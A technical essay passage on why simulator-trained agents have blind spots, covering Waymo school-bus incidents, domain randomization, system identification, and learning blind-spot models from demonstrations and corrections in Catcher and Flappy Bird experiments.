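The real crashes that seem closest to the ambulance example involved Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that requires constant human supervision. However, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) identifies the defect as Autopilot's controls doing too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers sixteen crashes into first-responder and road-maintenance vehicles. Forward collision warnings activated in most of them, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half, so the cars' other safety functions had often detected an obstacle. A weak or missing feature may also have contributed, since NHTSA asked Tesla about updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in the dark.

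Waymo's encounters with school buses make a better test, because its cars drive with no one at the wheel and official documents describe several incidents in detail. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car in Atlanta that approached such a bus from a side street on September 22, 2025. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued down the other side.

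Passing a bus this way is unacceptable under any sensible margin, so these incidents are the kind of failure the 2020 formula describes. Fitting the formula does not establish that a missing feature caused them, and the cause may differ between incidents.

For Atlanta, a missing feature is plausible. Waymo said that the flashing lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle (The Washington Times, 2025). If so, a bus with its signals on and one with its signals off could have looked alike in that respect. But there were other clues that the bus was unloading, because children were getting off on the car's side and the crossing arm at the front of the bus was extended. NHTSA's account doesn't establish whether the car's software detected these clues, so it's impossible to say whether the two situations were fully aliased.

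Waymo gave a different explanation for a wider group of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Its cars were stopping or had stopped for a bus, but drove on to get out of the way when the software determined that they might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The rule against blocking such vehicles already existed before the problem began with an August 2025 software release, which changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

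The cars had detected a reason to stop, and the behavior appeared after a software change. Waymo's remedy stopped the system from putting the rule about blocking ahead of the duty to remain stationary. On this evidence, the errors came from a bad prediction and a bad ordering of priorities rather than an unobserved feature, so the 2019 definition doesn't apply. However, the new prediction method may not have used the bus's lights. If so, that part of the software could have failed to distinguish a bus loading children from a bus waiting for the car to move, and the lights would be an ignored feature.

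An incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, after the fix, involved a different kind of failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car stopped and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The error came from the human assistant, whereas an agent with a typical blind spot wouldn't have sent the right query in the first place.

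None of these documents identifies training in a simulator as a cause. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the causes of the incidents, any related simulations, and its method of detecting and classifying stopped school buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). School Bus Fleet later reported that Waymo was working with the Austin school district on tests to better understand the buses' lighting patterns, which suggests that perception may have been part of the problem. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy, and NHTSA has not yet determined why, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

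## Why varying or tuning the simulator does not supply a missing feature

Roboticists have two standard ways to improve a simulator when an agent does well in it but badly in the real world. Domain randomization varies the simulator during training, and system identification fits its parameters to measurements from the real system. Both have a good record with friction, mass, delay and lighting, but neither on its own teaches the driving agent to treat an ambulance differently from a white van.

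### Domain randomization

The idea of randomizing simulators goes back at least to 1997. According to *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), Jakobi proposed that year that developers completely randomize every aspect of a simulator that has no basis in reality and slightly randomize the rest.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to camera images in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single picture. The training pictures came from a crude renderer, which put random colors and patterns on every surface, moved the lights and the camera, and added up to ten other objects as distractors. They hoped that with enough variety, a real photograph would look like one more random scene. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, and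 a robot using it picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, randomized the physics instead. Their robot arm learned to push a puck to a target while the simulator kept drawing new masses, friction, damping and delays, 95 parameters in all. If μ is one set of values and ρ is the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy π with the highest

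average, over μ drawn from ρ, of the return of π in the simulator with parameters μ.

On the real arm, a policy trained without randomization failed in all 10 attempts. The best policy trained with randomization, which also had memory, succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts.

Someone still has to choose the range over which each simulator parameter varies. A narrow range may miss the real value, and a wide one tends to produce an overcautious policy. Automatic domain randomization widens or narrows each range depending on how well the policy performs at the edges of that range. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a robot hand trained this way that had to solve a Rubik's cube needing 15 face rotations. It succeeded in 6 of 10 trials when sensors measured the angles of the cube's faces, and in 2 of 10 when a vision system estimated them. Ten trials give only a rough success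 rate, but the improvement came from better observations rather than more variation in the simulator.

### System identification

*AdaDexTrack* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers made a real robot's joints swing back and forth at several frequencies and amplitudes, and recorded the motion. An optimizer then searched for the joint stiffness P and damping D with which the simulated robot best reproduced the recordings, by minimizing

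L(P, D) = Σ ‖q_sim − q_real‖².

Here q is the joint state, and the sum is over every recorded moment. The researchers then randomized the robot's own parameters slightly and used wider ranges for the mass, friction and bounciness of the objects it handles.

*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared the two procedures on a pendulum. A second simulator stood in for the real system, with a pendulum mass of 2.0 and a rod length of 1.5. The engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for both. Scores were negative, and higher was better. A policy trained on the guess scored −771. Randomizing over the whole plausible range, which included the true values, gave −749, a difference too small to count as an improvement. Fitting the mass and length to ten measurement runs gave −344, and forty more runs barely improved the score.

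System identification can make up for a hidden quantity if that quantity has a single value in the world. Two pendulums of different mass can have the same angle and speed and still need different torques, so a policy that receives only the angle and speed can't tell them apart. But the real pendulum always has the same mass, and once the simulator is set to that mass, the policy never has to control any other pendulum. It still doesn't receive the mass, but it no longer needs to. This doesn't work when the hidden quantity varies, as it does when ambulances and vans share the roads.

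### The argument against both

In 2020, Ramakrishnan and colleagues objected that work on realistic simulators and randomized training assumes that the agent's representation is sufficient. The argument behind this objection has three premises:

- Randomization and fitting change the values of quantities that the simulator already contains.
- Training affects the agent's behavior only through its policy, and a policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone.
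- Aliased states give the same observation.

Let ξ stand for all the simulator's settings, including any randomization, and let π_ξ be the policy that results from training with them. If O(s₁) = O(s₂), then

π_ξ(O(s₁)) = π_ξ(O(s₂)) for every ξ.

Changing the simulator's settings can change the agent's action, but the agent will still take the same action for the ambulance and the van. A policy that picks actions at random would use the same probabilities for both vehicles.

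This equation is enough to show that varying or tuning the simulator does not supply an unobserved feature, whatever the simulator contains. The equation doesn't apply to an ignored feature, which is in the agent's input, so the argument for that case depends on the premise about what the simulator contains.

Recent robotics work supports this premise. Gao and colleagues note that even automatic randomization varies only the parameters someone selected for it. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) assumes that the list of fitted parameters can capture the main discrepancy between simulator and reality, and warns that predictions may be wrong if the list omits important effects.

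*World Models* (2026), a survey, credits Chen and colleagues with proving that randomization can succeed without any real-world data. Their proof requires the randomized simulators to cover real conditions adequately, so it doesn't apply when every simulated city lacks ambulances, however many variations there are.

Randomization can also teach an agent to ignore a useful feature. Tobin and colleagues gave every object a random texture so that their network would recognize the target by shape and size rather than color. But if an engineer considers flashing lights decorative and scatters them at random over ordinary vans, the agent learns from thousands of examples that lights have no bearing on what to do. Liu and colleagues recommend that evaluators test language-model agents in a similar way, by adding typos and rephrasing requests without altering the correct action. This works only if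 the evaluators are right about which changes leave the correct action the same.

### Adding the missing case

Adding ambulances to the simulator can work very well if the agent's input already contains the information needed to recognize them and the agent ignores it. Tobin and colleagues trained one version of their network on images without distractors. With a real object alone on the table, this version's average error was 1.5 cm, close to the full method's 1.3 cm. With other objects present, its error was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. The camera image had enough information to tell the target from the other objects, but training had never required the network to use it.

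The simulator doesn't have to contain the exact objects the agent will meet. In another test, Tobin and colleagues trained a network to find a can of Spam among geometric shapes, then put other groceries around the real can. The robot picked up the can in 9 of 10 trials. In the same way, a simulator with police cars and fire engines might teach an agent to respond to any flashing lights, including those of an ambulance it had never seen, but a simulator with only cars and trucks could not.

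Adding ambulances to the simulator helps less when the agent's input has nothing to distinguish them from vans, because the agent can only learn a better single response to both. With the loss values used earlier, if 2% of large white vehicles are ambulances, the average loss per encounter is 2 for driving on and 0.98 for pulling over. An agent trained without ambulances drives on, while one trained with the right share of them pulls over every time, which cuts its average loss by about half.

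The share of ambulances in the simulator matters, though. Designers often include extra rare events to give the agent enough practice. If ambulances make up 2% of these vehicles in the simulator but 0.5% on real roads, the agent learns to pull over for all of these vehicles, which is the worse choice on real roads. An agent that can see the lights avoids this problem, and extra ambulances help it learn faster.

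Randomization works best when one action is acceptable in every state that looks the same to the agent. The car in the earlier example needs 30 meters to stop on a dry road and 40 on a wet one, and the agent can't tell the roads apart. If training covers both and penalizes collisions heavily, the agent learns to start braking at 40 meters, which is safe on either road but more cautious than a dry one requires. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) describes such conservative behavior as a general drawback of randomization.

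### When the system's response reveals a hidden parameter

The argument depends on the policy having no memory. An agent with memory can compare its actions with what happened next and infer some hidden parameters from the result. For example, if a puck slides farther than expected after a push, the friction is probably low.

Peng and colleagues tested this on the real arm. A policy with a learned memory succeeded in 89% of 28 attempts, while one that received only the current state succeeded in 67% of 12. These samples are small, but the policy with memory also did better in simulation, where it succeeded 91% of the time compared with 83%. Adding the last eight states and actions to the input helped less, giving a 70% success rate on the real arm.

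Memory helped here because the simulator had varied the hidden parameters. When Peng and colleagues kept the puck's friction fixed during training, the real-world success rate fell from 89% to 48%, even though the policy still had memory. With a fixed delay between actions, it fell to 29%. Memory and randomization together can therefore compensate for a missing quantity when neither could alone, provided that the designers vary that quantity in training.

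The hidden quantity also has to affect something the agent observes. *Rapid Mismatch Estimation via Neural Network Informed Variational Inference* (2025) describes a robot arm with an unknown weight attached to its end. The method estimated the weight's properties from the arm's response in 226 milliseconds on average. But when the weight's center of mass was close to the axis of the arm's last joint, the weight caused almost no twist, and the exact position of its center of mass was hard to infer. Different causes can also have the same effect. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a block that resists a push, which may be heavy, rough or both. A robot can sometimes separate such causes by choosing its movements carefully, but not if every movement it can make gives the same result for each cause.

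Another common method is to train a "teacher" policy that receives hidden quantities directly from the simulator, and then train a "student" to imitate it from ordinary sensor readings. Gao and colleagues point out that the student cannot recover information that its observations do not determine. A teacher that knew which vehicles were ambulances would pull over for them, but a student that could not tell ambulances from other large white vehicles could at best learn how often the teacher pulls over for large white vehicles.

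A driving agent also needs the evidence in time to act on it. A robot can first push a puck gently to see how it moves, but a driving agent can't safely drive on to find out whether a white vehicle is an ambulance, because if it is, driving on is already the mistake.

### When no parameter values fit

System identification can be informative even when it fails. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a check called offline replay error. Engineers record what a real system did, repeat the same actions in the simulator, and average the squared differences between the real and simulated states. If no choice of parameters brings this error down to the level of measurement noise, the simulator is probably missing something. Climate modelers face the same problem. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) uses the term structural error for a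 mismatch that no parameter values can remove, after allowing for known uncertainties.

The car with two stopping distances shows how this could expose a missing feature. Suppose half of the recorded stops were on wet roads and the simulator has a single setting for grip. The best fit is a stopping distance of 35 meters, which is wrong by 5 meters every time. If the measurements are accurate to half a meter, noise can't explain errors that large. The errors fall into two groups, which suggests a hidden condition with two values. That condition might be rain, worn tires or a heavy load.

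A car relying on the fitted value of 35 meters would overshoot by 5 meters on a wet road. The Earth-system paper recommends leaving measurements with structural error out of the fitting, because otherwise the parameters shift to compensate for something they cannot represent.

A good fit is weak evidence that nothing is missing. In one test in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025), the observed pendulum gradually lost its swing, while the simulated one swung forever. The method could not distinguish this missing effect from a change in the parameters it was estimating. A simulator's failure to represent ambulances could be even harder to detect. An ambulance that moves just like a van produces no replay error in distance or speed, because the difference lies in the penalty for driving on, which replay error doesn't measure. And if the recordings contain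 no ambulances, the simulator can fit them without representing ambulances.

Engineers can also correct a simulator's errors without identifying their cause, by training a network on the differences between simulated and real motion and adding its output to the simulator's predictions. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend such residual models when the simulator's basic assumptions are wrong, for instance when it treats a flexible body as rigid. *TAM* (2026) describes networks that replace the simulator's equations for a motor to account for delays and hidden internal states. But if a network receives the same input in two situations, it gives the same correction in both, which will be an average of what each one needs.

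### Realistic and learned simulators

Simulators have improved a great deal since the papers on blind spots appeared. Some now use ray tracing to produce photorealistic images. Others reconstruct real places in three dimensions from photographs. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) reports that navigation policies trained in such reconstructions have worked in the real world without further training.

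Gao and colleagues report an especially large gain from adding simulated data to real demonstrations. Across six real tasks, on a robot arm and a humanoid, average success rose from 45% to 83%. The simulated data included scenes that resembled the real task without copying it exactly, as well as more general practice environments. Results like this are a good reason to invest in simulators, and the real demonstrations may contain distinctions that the simulated scenes lack. But a six-task average is not enough to determine whether any of the remaining failures came from states that the robot could not tell apart.

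More realistic images can help with an ignored feature. If ambulances in the simulator look like real ones, an agent that learns to recognize their lights there is more likely to recognize them on the road. But a photorealistic city without ambulances has the same gap as a crudely drawn one. Reconstruction from photographs has a similar limit, since it reproduces only what the photographs show.

The strongest argument for better simulators comes from world models, which are neural networks that learn to predict how an environment will develop and respond to actions. Aljalbout and colleagues see them as a promising alternative to hand-built simulators because they can learn from real data. This weakens the premise that a simulator contains only what its designers thought of. If the training footage includes ambulances, a world model may generate them even if no one decided to include them.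 An agent trained in it could then learn to use a feature whose importance nobody had noticed.

For this to happen, the footage must contain enough ambulances for the model to learn how they look and what happens around them. The reward, which designers usually write themselves, must penalize blocking one. The model's predictions must also be accurate in the situations that matter. In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a learned model of a legged robot predicted stable walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the reference simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues add that small errors compound over long predictions and that world models generalize poorly to new environments.

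Varying or tuning the simulator does not help with an unobserved feature, because the agent still lacks the input. A world model learned from the agent's own sensor data has the same limitation. At best, it could learn how often driving past a large white vehicle leads to a bad outcome, so the agent could again only compromise between cases it cannot tell apart. Engineers might learn from a world model trained on richer data, such as data that includes sound, that a microphone is worth installing.

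Even with a learned simulator, someone has to decide which sensors to record, where to collect the data and which outcomes to penalize. Designers of a hand-built simulator must also choose what it contains. Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe for successful transfer starts with a simulation that represents all the variables relevant to the application. But an engineer who knows to include ambulances is already aware of that blind spot. Drivers also know about ambulances, even if nobody has asked them to list features, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues used human feedback instead.

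## What demonstrations and corrections reveal

A driver can give an agent feedback through demonstrations or corrections. In a demonstration, the driver does the task and the agent compares its own choices with the driver's. In a correction, the driver watches the agent and steps in when it is about to do something unacceptable. In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used both kinds of feedback to train a blind-spot model, which gives the probability that an observation is a blind spot. They extended the method in 2020.

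Training starts with an agent that has already learned a policy in the simulator. The agent enters the world with an oracle who sees the true state, and it collects a limited number of labels, each marking one of its actions as acceptable or unacceptable. A learning program uses these labels to produce a classifier, C, and a threshold, t. For an observation o, C(o) is the estimated probability that o is a blind spot. If C(o) is above t, the agent asks the oracle what to do. Otherwise it follows its old policy.

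### Why not retrain the policy

Ramakrishnan and colleagues advise against using the same feedback to change the agent's policy when the agent can't observe the missing feature, because the new action would still apply to both ambulances and vans. A blind-spot model leaves the policy unchanged and lets the agent ask an oracle, which can tell the vehicles apart. The agent then pulls over for the ambulance and drives on beside the van, and its only loss is the penalty for asking.

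If a driver corrects the agent at one ambulance after it has passed 199 vans without incident, the blind-spot model only has to learn, correctly, that driving on near large white vehicles is sometimes unacceptable.

This argument assumes that an oracle is available whenever the agent acts, not just while it collects labels. It is also much weaker for ignored features, because retraining can correct the errors that come from ignoring them. An agent with only a blind-spot model would keep asking for help that retraining could make unnecessary.

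Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, change the policy cautiously. Their agent keeps its original task reward and uses feedback to learn a separate penalty for side effects. It then computes a new policy that reduces the penalty without giving up more than a set amount of the original reward. They state that the method requires a sufficiently rich state representation, which an agent with an unobserved feature lacks.

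### The premise that blind spots follow a pattern

Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that blind spots correlate with features available to the agent. Without that correlation, a blind-spot model couldn't make useful predictions about the many unlabeled observations the agent will encounter.

If ambulances instead came in every size and color, in the same proportions as other vehicles, each kind of vehicle would include the same share of ambulances, and the labels would contain no pattern to learn. Under the 2020 definition, every view of a vehicle would be a blind spot, because any vehicle could be an ambulance. A model that flagged them all would be correct, but the agent would have to ask about every vehicle. When size and color correlate with being an ambulance, the agent might have to ask about only the 2% of vehicles that are large and white.

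Saisubramanian and colleagues tested what happens when the helpful features are removed. In one task, a robot pushes a box across a floor and dirties some surfaces but not others. They removed the surface type from its features, leaving only whether it was pushing the box. In another, a car splashes pedestrians if it drives through puddles at high speed. They removed the puddles and pedestrians from its features, leaving only the car's speed. The same action in what looked like the same state could now be penalized one time and not the next, and the agents became worse at avoiding side effects. From speed alone, the car could learn at most that driving fast is sometimes harmful.

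The correlation also has to hold wherever the agent is used. If the agent collects its labels in a city with white ambulances and then moves to one with yellow ambulances, its model will flag white vans by mistake and miss the ambulances.

### Two kinds of label noise

The oracle judges the agent in one real state at a time, but the agent has to record that judgment under whatever it observed. The resulting labels therefore do not reliably show whether an observation is a blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise in them.

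State representation noise occurs because the oracle and the agent describe the world with different features. For example, an agent may represent both vans and ambulances as "large white vehicle". When it drives past a van, the oracle judges this acceptable, and the agent records an acceptable label for "large white vehicle". After three vans and an ambulance, that observation has three acceptable labels and one unacceptable one, although each label was correct for the actual vehicle. This noise can hide a blind spot, but it can't make a safe observation look like one.

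Action mismatch noise occurs when the agent sees only what the oracle did and treats any difference from its own choice as an error. Suppose a driver behind a slow truck changes lanes when the agent would have stayed put. Both choices are acceptable, but the agent records the label "unacceptable" for a situation it would have handled well. An agent that trusted every such label would ask for help far too often.

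### Five ways to collect labels

The experiments compared five feedback conditions. State representation noise is present in all of them, because the agent always has the same limited features.

For corrections, the agent does the task while the oracle watches. If the agent is about to do something unacceptable, the oracle stops it and names another action, which the agent takes before continuing. An interruption counts as an "unacceptable" label, and no interruption counts as an "acceptable" one.

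For demonstrations, the oracle does the task and takes the best action at every step. The agent receives its usual observations and works out what it would have done, so a driver, for example, would have to demonstrate in a car with the agent's sensors. With raw mismatches, the agent records an acceptable label when the two actions match and an unacceptable one when they differ. With reviewed mismatches, the agent then asks the oracle about each difference, which removes the action mismatch noise.

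The other two conditions use states picked at random. In one, the oracle judges the agent's action in each state, and in the other, the agent compares its action with the oracle's. No one could place a driver in randomly chosen traffic situations, so these conditions serve only as baselines.

| Condition | Who or what determines the states | Basis of the label | Action mismatch noise |
|---|---|---|---|
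| Corrections | The agent's policy, with interruptions | Oracle's judgment | No |
| Demonstrations, raw | The oracle's policy | Match or mismatch | Yes |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | The oracle's policy | Match, or oracle's judgment of a mismatch | No |
| Random states, direct | Chance | Oracle's judgment | No |
| Random states, raw | Chance | Match or mismatch | Yes |

Reviewed demonstrations serve mainly to separate two possible causes of poor results, action mismatch noise and the states each method visits. They cover the same states as raw demonstrations, so any difference in results between reviewed and raw demonstrations comes from the noise. They are as free of that noise as corrections, so any difference from corrections comes from the states visited.

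Before the experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected corrections to be the most informative form of feedback that people could realistically give. They also expected demonstrations to be easier to obtain, since nobody has to supervise the agent constantly.

### Catcher and Flappy Bird

The researchers tested the method on two simple video games. In each, the agent trained on one version, which served as the simulator, and then moved to an altered version, which served as the real world.

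In Catcher, a fruit falls straight down from a random position at the top of the screen. The agent controls a paddle at the bottom, which can move left, move right or stay still. Its state features are the paddle's horizontal position, x_p, and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions, x_f and y_f. On a screen of width W, the reward in training is

W − |x_p − x_f|,

so the agent learns to get under the fruit. In the altered game, the left half of the screen works as before, but some of the fruits on the right half are bad. For a bad fruit, the reward is

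|x_p − x_f|, with an extra −100 when x_p = x_f.

The agent's features don't include the type of fruit. On a screen 10 units wide, being directly under a good fruit earns 10, and being directly under a bad one earns −100. The position the agent learned to seek, directly under the fruit, is therefore the most dangerous one in the altered game. The game satisfies the correlation premise by design, because bad fruits fall only on the right and the agent can observe each fruit's position.

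In Flappy Bird, the agent steers a bird through the gap between an upper and a lower pipe by flapping upward or letting gravity pull the bird down. It observes the heights of the two pipes and the bird, the bird's speed, and the bird's distance from the pipes. It earns a reward of 10 for getting through, loses 10 for crashing, and gains 0.1 whenever it flies above a certain height, so it learns to fly high and swoop down to the low gaps. In the altered game, some pipes are steel and others are copper, and the agent can't observe the material. Steel pipes work as before. Copper pipes near the ground can cause strong winds, so the agent now earns 0.1 for approaching them low and loses 100 for approaching them high.

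Both experiments used a simulated oracle instead of people. To build it, the researchers trained another agent on the altered game with the missing feature included. They used its Q-values to calculate how much value each action loses, then chose a percentile of these losses as the margin for an acceptable action. A strict oracle accepts only the best action. The lenient oracle in Catcher accepted any action whose loss was below the 95th percentile, so it objected to roughly the 5% of actions that lose the most value. In Flappy Bird, the cutoff was the 70th percentile. A lenient oracle leaves fewer blind spots to find, and it also increases action mismatch noise, because more of the agent's differences from the oracle are acceptable.

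### How well each kind of feedback worked

Once the agent had collected its labels, an algorithm combined those for each observation into a single estimate, a step covered in the next section. The classifier then learned from these estimates. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured the result with the F1-score, which combines precision, P, the share of alarms that are right, with recall, R, the share of blind spots found:

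F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The score runs from 0 to 1. In Catcher, the results were as follows, where "seen" observations had appeared in the feedback and "unseen" ones had not:

| Condition | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, direct | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, raw | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |
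| Demonstrations, raw | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Demonstrations, reviewed | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |

With random states and a strict oracle, the model was almost perfect even on observations it had never seen. The agent's features and the classifier were therefore good enough to predict the blind spots. Demonstrations and corrections scored lower mainly because of the states in which the agent collected its labels.

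Demonstrations and corrections scored about the same under a strict oracle, which interrupts the agent whenever it departs from the best action. A corrected agent therefore follows nearly the same path as a demonstrator.

A lenient oracle lets the agent act on its own for longer, and the scores diverge. On unseen observations, corrections scored 0.520, raw demonstrations 0.274 and reviewed demonstrations 0.152. A model scoring 0.152 would find only about 8% of the blind spots if it raised no false alarms. If it found all of them, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

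The result for reviewed demonstrations is surprising, because reviewing only replaces wrong labels with correct ones. Random states show a similar pattern, with direct judgments scoring 0.700 and raw mismatches 0.833.

### Why good demonstrators miss the danger

The best way to play the altered version of Catcher is to move toward good fruits and away from bad ones. A demonstration therefore contains many moments when the paddle is directly under a fruit, but the fruit is nearly always good. The agent would have gone there too, so these moments count as matches. As a result, demonstrations show almost no mismatches for the most dangerous observation in the game.

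Some mismatches occur farther away, where the demonstrator moves away from a bad fruit and the agent would have moved toward it. A lenient oracle doesn't object to one step toward a fruit that is still far off, so most of these mismatches are false alarms. But they are nearly the only warnings in the data. When the agent asks about them, the oracle says that its action would have been acceptable, and the warnings disappear. With few unacceptable labels left, the system underestimates how common blind spots are. The agent then moves toward bad fruits without asking for help and gets into situations that no demonstration covered.

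The false alarms also made the agent with raw mismatches safer in play than its F1-score suggests. It asked for help while it was still far from a bad fruit, and the oracle told it to move away. Similarly, with reviewed demonstrations in Flappy Bird, the lenient oracle approved of the agent's choices when the agent began approaching a copper pipe, so the agent didn't ask for help there and ended up flying high.

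Corrections avoid much of this problem because the agent chooses the actions. It heads for bad fruits just as it would on its own, so the labels come from situations it is likely to meet. But a good corrector steers it away before it reaches the worst of these situations. If the agent later starts a round close to a bad fruit, its model has little data about that position.

To check that this was the cause, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the agent play without interruption while the oracle silently labeled its actions. The model trained on these labels did much better than the one trained on ordinary corrections. The oracle applied the same standard in both cases, so the improvement came from letting the agent reach the dangerous states. Nobody could safely collect data this way on a real road, and the researchers included it only for comparison.

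Demonstrations reveal less about a danger when a skilled person can avoid it altogether. Drivers can't avoid meeting ambulances, so recordings of ordinary driving would show drivers pulling over. But the recordings would rarely show an ambulance stuck behind the car, because a good driver would already have moved aside.

Saisubramanian and colleagues' experiments on side effects support these results. Corrections needed relatively few labels in both the box-pushing and driving tasks. Raw demonstrations were better than no feedback, but when side effects were avoidable, more demonstrations didn't always reduce them, because they included too few examples of harmful actions and no information about states the demonstrator never visited. Approving or rejecting actions in random states reduced side effects substantially after 500 labels, provided the simulated person objected to mild harms as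 well as severe ones.

An agent doesn't need labels from everywhere. When Saisubramanian and colleagues let agents explore on their own and receive penalties, the agents covered only a narrow region around their usual routes. This was often enough for them to learn to avoid side effects, because they spent most of their time there. That is a good reason to prefer corrections to demonstrations when both are feasible, since corrections cover the agent's usual routes rather than the oracle's.

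### Spreading a correction to later states

As a first remedy, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried predicting where the agent would have gone if the oracle had not stopped it. The system uses the correction data to estimate how each action changes the agent's observations. When the agent receives an unacceptable label, the system predicts the next few observations and labels them unacceptable too.

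Suppose the paddle is three units from a bad fruit and moving toward it when the oracle intervenes. The system predicts that the paddle would next have been two units away, then one, then directly under the fruit, and it marks all three positions. This warns the agent about the most dangerous position, even though it has never been there.

In Catcher, spreading the labels brought the agent's reward close to what it achieved with labels from uninterrupted play, while keeping the safety of corrections. In Flappy Bird, the agent already earned much more reward with ordinary corrections than it would have by never asking for help. Spreading the labels brought its reward closer to that of an agent that always asks.

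Because the predictions can be wrong, or the predicted observation can be harmless, an unacceptable label no longer proves that there is a blind spot, and the agent may ask for help more often than it needs to. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a few unnecessary requests in exchange for safety. Catcher is also an easy case because good and bad fruits fall the same way, so the agent can predict their movement without knowing their type. If the hidden feature also affected movement, the predictions would average over situations that the agent can't tell apart.

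Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, developed a similar idea for retraining a policy. When a person takes over from their simulated car, the system assumes that the person would also prefer the same corrective action to the car's own action in each of the next L predicted states. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the difference in return between the human's policy and the learned one is at most of the order of

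√(ε + δ_label) + δ_state.

Here ε measures how well training fits the labels, δ_label measures how far the labels depart from what the person would do, and δ_state measures how far the labeled states differ from those the agent visits. A larger L reduces δ_state because the labels cover more of the agent's path, but it increases δ_label because an action that is right now may be wrong half a second later. In the driving tests, the best L was 4 steps, or about 0.4 seconds.

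With a real person supervising, the car completed 76% of its test drives after 10,000 steps of training, and the person had to drive for 2,900 of those steps. The best competing method reached 46% and needed the person to drive for 4,900 steps. In a separate test with a simulated expert, success fell from 81% to 42% when Cai and colleagues trained only on the expert's driving and left out the predicted states. Much of the gain therefore came from extending the corrections to predicted states.

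The predictions didn't have to be very accurate. A simple model that treated all other vehicles as stationary gave 78% success, compared with 81% for predictions from the full simulator. However, all these tests were in simulation, and the method assumes that the agent observes the full state. The results are good evidence that spreading corrections helps with coverage, but they don't show whether it helps when a feature is missing.

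### Adding corrections to demonstrations

The other remedy is to start with demonstrations, which are easier to collect, and then add a limited period of supervision. In Catcher, Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the agent 250 labels from demonstrations and then added increasing numbers of corrections. The corrections considerably improved the F1-score on seen observations and also improved prediction on unseen ones. The agent earned considerably more reward than with demonstrations alone. In Flappy Bird, where the agent started with 1,000 labels from demonstrations, adding corrections also increased its reward.

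When the researchers measured reward in Catcher, they also spread the added corrections to predicted future states, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary corrections alone would have helped.

The best order for the two kinds of feedback may depend on the task. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) combined them in several simulated tasks. Starting with demonstrations led to fewer side effects for the same amount of feedback when a robot had to push a box past hazards, but starting with corrections worked better when a robot had to cross a room where it couldn't avoid breaking some vases. Anand and Saisubramanian consider it impractical to work out the best order in advance, so their agent chooses the form of feedback as it learns. It weighs how much it has learned from each form so far, the effort involved, and the chance that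 the person will respond.

### When the oracle is a person

Unlike a human supervisor, a simulated oracle responds instantly and never loses concentration. Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave delayed corrections to future work, because the agent has to work out which earlier action the person objected to. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 meters in half a second, so a late correction can attach the "unacceptable" label to the wrong observation. If a distracted supervisor misses a mistake, the agent treats the silence as approval.

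Cai and colleagues reduced the delay by showing the supervisor the car's predicted path for the next second, so they could take over before a collision. But earlier intervention also keeps the agent farther from the dangerous states, which makes spreading the labels more important.

Demonstrations from people contain mistakes too. In the 2021 study by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, participants memorized recipes and prepared the dishes in a mock kitchen where they couldn't tell salt from sugar. This confusion caused errors in about 7% of their actions, and other problems, such as forgetting an ingredient, caused errors in another 17%. The task was deliberately hard, and a skilled driver would make far fewer mistakes. But when a demonstrator makes a mistake and the agent would have acted correctly, the agent labels its own good action as unacceptable.

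Demonstrations are more misleading when the demonstrator makes the same mistake as the agent, because the agent then records a match. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles also drove past the stopped school bus. If an agent with the same fault had learned from a recording of one of those drivers, it would have counted passing the bus as acceptable.

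## Learning from noisy labels when blind spots are rare

After the feedback period, the agent has to combine each observation's labels into a single estimate of whether that observation is a blind spot, and then predict which observations it never visited are blind spots. Both steps are hard because blind spots are rare, and even a real one looks harmless on most visits.

### What a clean record proves

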